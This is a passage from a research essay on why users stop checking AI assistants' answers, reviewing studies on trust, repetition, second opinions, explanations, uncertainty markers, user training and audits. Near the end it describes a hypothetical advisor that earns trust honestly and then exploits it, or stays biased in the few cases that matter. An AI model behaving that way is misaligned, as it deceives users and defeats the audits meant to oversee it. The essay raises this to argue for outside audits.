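| Her questions are also ones whose answers she can't check | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| The assistant also supplies most of what she hears | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

If the assistant is wrong on 10% of answers throughout, she discovers 6.4 errors per hundred answers at the start and 0.5 at the end. To her, the assistant appears to make about one-thirteenth as many errors as before, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

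Repetition matters at the last stage, when somebody does contradict the assistant, because the user has read the assistant's claim several times and is hearing the opposing claim for the first time.

Each change does less damage by itself. If the user only stopped checking, she would still discover 40% of errors, and if she only heard less from other people, she would discover about 54%. Uncheckable questions are the worst single change because they rule out checking and hide the consequences. Even then, other people would reveal 25% of the errors.

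### Which links researchers have tested

The link between a good record and less checking has the best support, which comes from experiments with flight simulators and with recruiters. For chatbots, the closest evidence is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which assistants argued for true or false answers to scientific reasoning questions. They were very persuasive even when the answers were false. When participants had access to outside feedback, an assistant's past record affected how much it persuaded them. This shows that a record changes what people accept within an experiment, but not that months of good answers make them stop checking.

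The next link follows partly from logic, since an error that nobody sees can't lower anyone's trust. The claim that trust in an assistant earned on checkable questions carries over in full to uncheckable ones is still an inference.

Greater reliance should also increase dominance, because a user who likes her assistant's answers will ask it more and other people less. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 participants to talk about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to a group without AI. People generally preferred to take advice from friends and family. Compared with the neutral version, the flattering one narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations) on what people felt inclined to do. The effect came mainly from feeling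 understood, and greater certainty did not explain it, so an assistant may come to dominate personal advice without being especially accurate.

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports an experiment that varied both trust and repetition. People gave higher truth ratings to statements from sources they trusted and to statements they had read before, but neither effect changed the size of the other. If a trusted assistant repeats a claim, trust and repetition should therefore each make it seem truer, but trust shouldn't strengthen the effect of repetition.

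In the same experiment, participants rated statements that contradicted ones they had read earlier as less true than entirely new statements, although they didn't know the facts. If an assistant has already told a user that a supplement works, she may find a newspaper's correction less believable than if she had never heard the assistant's claim. Repeating an error could therefore make people less likely to believe a correction from another source, but nobody seems to have tested this with a chatbot. No published experiment appears to have varied all four conditions, either.

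### Five sources compared

Familiar sources give some idea of how the conditions combine. The entries are rough judgements, and those for doctors and satellite navigation are based on common experience, not a study.

| Source | Trust earned by accuracy | Dominance | Repetition | Uncheckable answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State broadcasting in wartime Germany | Lost as the war went badly | Strong, apart from letters and rumour | Yes | Some, but people could see the air raids | Many stopped believing it |
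| State schooling | Respect for teachers more than a record | Strong | For years | Many | Some attitudes lasted for life |
| Family doctor | Partly, with a licence as well | Often strong on health | Occasional | Many | Patients mostly follow the advice, while colleagues and regulators catch some errors |
| Satellite navigation | Yes | Strong during the journey | Little | Few, since the road shows the mistake | Drivers follow it almost automatically and usually find out soon when it is wrong |
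| Today's assistants | Often | Strong on some subjects | Possible, but nobody has counted | Many | Users question a minority of answers, and the long-term effect is unknown |

A dominant broadcaster that repeated its claims still failed to persuade people who had caught it lying. Trust alone does limited harm when a driver follows a navigation system, because she soon sees that a bad instruction has put her on the wrong road. State schooling changed pupils' beliefs without a record of accuracy, so the four conditions don't all have to hold. But those pupils were young and had no choice, so they are a poor guide to how adults respond to an AI assistant.

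The most useful comparison for a trusted AI advisor is a doctor. Patients trust their doctor on matters they can't check and often get no other opinion, yet this seldom leads to disaster, partly because other people who can judge the doctor's work do so on the patients' behalf.

The entry for assistants draws on Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, who studied conversations from 2023 to 2025 that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They found 368,644 replies to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The true rate of checking could be higher, because some users who moved on may have looked the answer up elsewhere. But most of the visible checks were questions to the same assistant, such as whether it was sure, and these are much weaker than asking a pharmacist.

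How often users checked also varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Conversations this sceptical were more common when people had opened with a technical problem (14.0%) than when they had asked for help with writing (5.2%). This fits the idea that people check more when mistakes are easy to see, since they may be more likely to question code that fails to run than a dull paragraph.

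### Weeks and months of use

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session. Such experiments can't show a process that builds over months, but a few longer studies exist.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines and images were real, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But by the last session, their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower than in the first. They recognised real news as well as before but missed more fakes.

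The decline may not mean that participants had lost the skill of spotting fakes. At the start of the last session, before they used the chatbot, they scored only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, and this difference was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness right after using it explains part of the decline. The study can't separate the two because it had no comparison group that never used the chatbot. It does show that a month of conversations with an accurate advisor didn't teach people to spot fakes without it.

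Reliance on AI may grow even as enthusiasm for it fades. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people three times over more than a year. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, an increase of 0.39 standard deviations, while their positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened. The ratings are self-reported, and AI improved over that year, so greater dependence may have been reasonable. Still, the survey suggests that cooler attitudes don't necessarily mean more careful use.

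*Open Questions* also describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues of logistics professionals, whose trust in an AI system grew over time although they recognised its flaws. Someone who knows where a tool fails can sensibly trust it more elsewhere. But the study doesn't show what the professionals would have done about flaws they couldn't see.

### Whether a visible error or a rival source is enough

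A visible error should interrupt the process by lowering the user's trust and prompting her to check again. The experiment on consistently wrong assistants supports this, since participants' ratings of their assistant's accuracy and helpfulness followed its real performance fairly well. They also told true claims from false ones better when the assistant had a mixed record than when it was consistently unhelpful. One explanation is that an unpredictable advisor makes people judge each claim for themselves. People who monitored automation with varying reliability were also more alert, perhaps for the same reason.

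In ordinary conversations the effect may not last long. If doubting one answer made users warier in general, they should question the next answer more often. Biswas and Lin found that they did, but mostly because some conversations were sceptical throughout. Within the same conversation, users who had just questioned an answer ranged from slightly less likely to about eight percentage points more likely to question the next one, depending on the method. The records don't show whether the questioned answers were wrong, so this is only indirect evidence about errors.

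A rival source can reveal mistakes that have no visible consequences, but the user still has to decide whom to believe. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports two experiments in which 944 people classified film reviews as positive or negative with a recommendation from an AI model. Participants who always saw a second opinion as well accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones, so their accuracy didn't change significantly. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

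In a third experiment, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once seemed to accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who chose to ask may have been more careful anyway. The experiments used an older kind of AI that gave a verdict without conversation, and participants could read each review for themselves. A user who can't judge the answer at all would find a disagreement harder to resolve.

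A visible error or a rival source can therefore restore checking, but neither does so reliably. The error has to make the user doubt the assistant on the subjects where it is unreliable. The rival source has to reach her, and foreign news never reached most of the Beijing students who were given free access to it. It also has to be correct on the points the assistant gets wrong.

### Making answers cheaper to check

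If users stop checking because it takes more effort than it's worth, making checks easier should restore some of it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its proposed path, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

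In large mazes, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers. The path made no difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. A written list of turns didn't help either, because following it took a lot of work. In the clearest version, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted any wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. The highlighted path had a larger effect than the higher payment (2.47 against 0.93 on the statistical model's scale).

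These results support the checking rule, but errors were easier to detect in the mazes than in most advice. A wrong path had to cross a wall somewhere, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer with no visible gap. In a later study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a full document, a few passages picked out by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, with comparable quality. The explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate.

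*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment with a similar result. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while source citations made them less likely to accept wrong ones. An aid seems to help when it gives users something to check the answer against, and to do harm when it only gives them another reason to believe it.

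Assistants often failed to supply such evidence in the conversations Biswas and Lin studied. About 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.3% contained a web address. Their software overcounted appeals to authority, and the records may have lost some links. After correcting for the overcounting, there were still around 16 answers that appealed to authority for every one that contained a web address.

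### Thinking first and stating doubt

Another approach is to make users think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such methods on people who were choosing which ingredient of a meal to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. Participants accepted 64% of the AI's wrong choices of ingredient when it simply explained its suggestions, and 48% with these methods. When they also had to name the best replacement, acceptance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

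| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanations | 56% | 8% |
| AI with thinking prompts | 57% | 27% |

The prompts recovered 19 of the 41 points of accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, without reducing accuracy overall, but people found the system more complex. The fall in acceptance of the AI's advice was clearer among those who said they enjoyed hard thinking, so prompts may help least the people who rely on AI most readily.

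This was an early experiment with a simulated AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a more recent trial with 400 people, which tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that implied a conclusion without stating it. According to that summary, the warnings changed people's awareness more than their behavior. Making people work harder for the answer changed how much they relied on it but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

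Stated uncertainty ought to be more useful than a general warning, because it could direct users to the answers that need checking. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain. If 25 of the errors are among the marked answers, a marked answer has a 25% chance of being wrong and an unmarked answer has a 2.8% chance. A user with a checking threshold of 4.2% should check only the marked answers. If her checks catch 80% of the errors in them, she will find 20 of the 50 errors.

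Without the marks, every answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, so she should check them all and would find 40 errors. The marks therefore lead her to accept 20 more wrong answers, and if she loses an hour to each, she loses 20 hours. They also save her 900 two-minute checks, or 30 hours. Overall she saves 10 hours, but she may mind the extra errors if some of them concern medicines.

In real conversations, users check answers slightly more often when the assistant expresses uncertainty. Biswas and Lin estimated that users were about 10% more likely to check such an answer, relative to accepting it, and 4% more likely to dispute it. This may only be because the assistant expresses doubt about harder questions, which users would check anyway.

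### Training and outside audits

Training could help users recognise which answers to doubt. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire, developed across six studies with 1,341 people, that measures how much people tend to verify AI answers, learn how the systems work and reflect on the consequences of using them. People who scored higher reported using more ways of verifying answers and judged a chatbot's claims more accurately. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people who knew more about chatbots gave more correct answers and those who trusted it more gave fewer. Neither result shows that teaching people these habits would make them more accurate.

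In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some of their 274 participants to role-play a language model going through its training, and others to watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then met a chatbot that asked for a donation to a real charity, asked for money without any good cause, or recommended a hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had done the role-play. If it would otherwise have persuaded 50% of them, it would have persuaded about 37%.

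The result only just reached statistical significance. Participants met the chatbot shortly after the lesson, so the benefit may not last. The chatbot also raised fewer donations for the real charity, though the experiment was too small to test each case separately. Training might have made people harder to persuade in general without making them better judges. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests the role-play did more than lower trust.

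Training users does little for answers they can't check, so someone else has to test those answers. Goldhaber's *The Levels of Trust* warns of an advisor that is honest 99% of the time and biased in the 1% of cases that matter. A user who thoroughly checks 20 random answers has an 18% chance of seeing a biased one. An auditor who tests 300 has a 95% chance, provided the test includes the kinds of question that bring out the bias and the auditor can recognise it.

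Goldhaber also considers an advisor that earns trust honestly and then starts to exploit it. An audit before the change would find nothing wrong. He therefore wants developers to give structured arguments for why their systems will stay trustworthy, and public institutions to verify those arguments. Marchal and colleagues add that technical systems should record where information came from. These are proposals, and evidence that audits change how people use assistants is hard to find.

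A favourable audit could make users less careful. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment put in less effort when they were told their tool was more accurate, and a published score would give users the same kind of information. A good score on easy questions might then lead users to accept more wrong answers to hard ones. Auditors could reduce this risk by publishing separate error rates for medicine, law and other subjects that users can't judge for themselves.

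### Learning to judge AI

People may not need any of these remedies if they learn to judge AI advice, as they learned to discount advertising. AI assistants are new, so today's experiments could be measuring beginners' mistakes.

There are some signs that people learn from experience to check AI's answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems. In 9.8% of them, people described comparing answers from several models, and in about 19.6% they asked the forum to review an AI's answer. They did this without being trained to, but they had a lot to lose, and people who accepted a chatbot's legal advice without question had less reason to post. Lau and colleagues found that frequent users of AI scored higher on critical thinking about it. This would fit learning from experience, though curious people may simply use AI more and question it more.

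The comparison with advertising offers limited reassurance. Advertisements usually identify the seller, and a customer who buys a bad product learns to be warier of the next advertisement. An assistant's interests are less obvious, and users learn little from answers they can't check. People also don't fully resist advertising. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that repetition raised belief both in settings with a lot of advertising and in settings with little. The effect was absent when people focused on whether statements were accurate, so participants could resist it but evidently didn't do so by habit.

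A good test of learning would follow new users for a year and occasionally give them wrong answers. Suppose they start by accepting 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If after a year they still accept 90% of right answers but only 50% of wrong ones, they have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. If they accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, they have mostly become more suspicious. A comparison group that starts using the assistant at the end of the year would show whether experience caused the change or the public as a whole had become more careful.

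The test should include questions that participants can't check but the researchers can. Users couldn't learn to spot the assistant's errors on these questions directly, but they could learn which subjects to take to a doctor or a lawyer. If experienced users did this more often than beginners, and did it most on the subjects where the assistant was least reliable, that would be good evidence that people can adapt even where they never see their mistakes.
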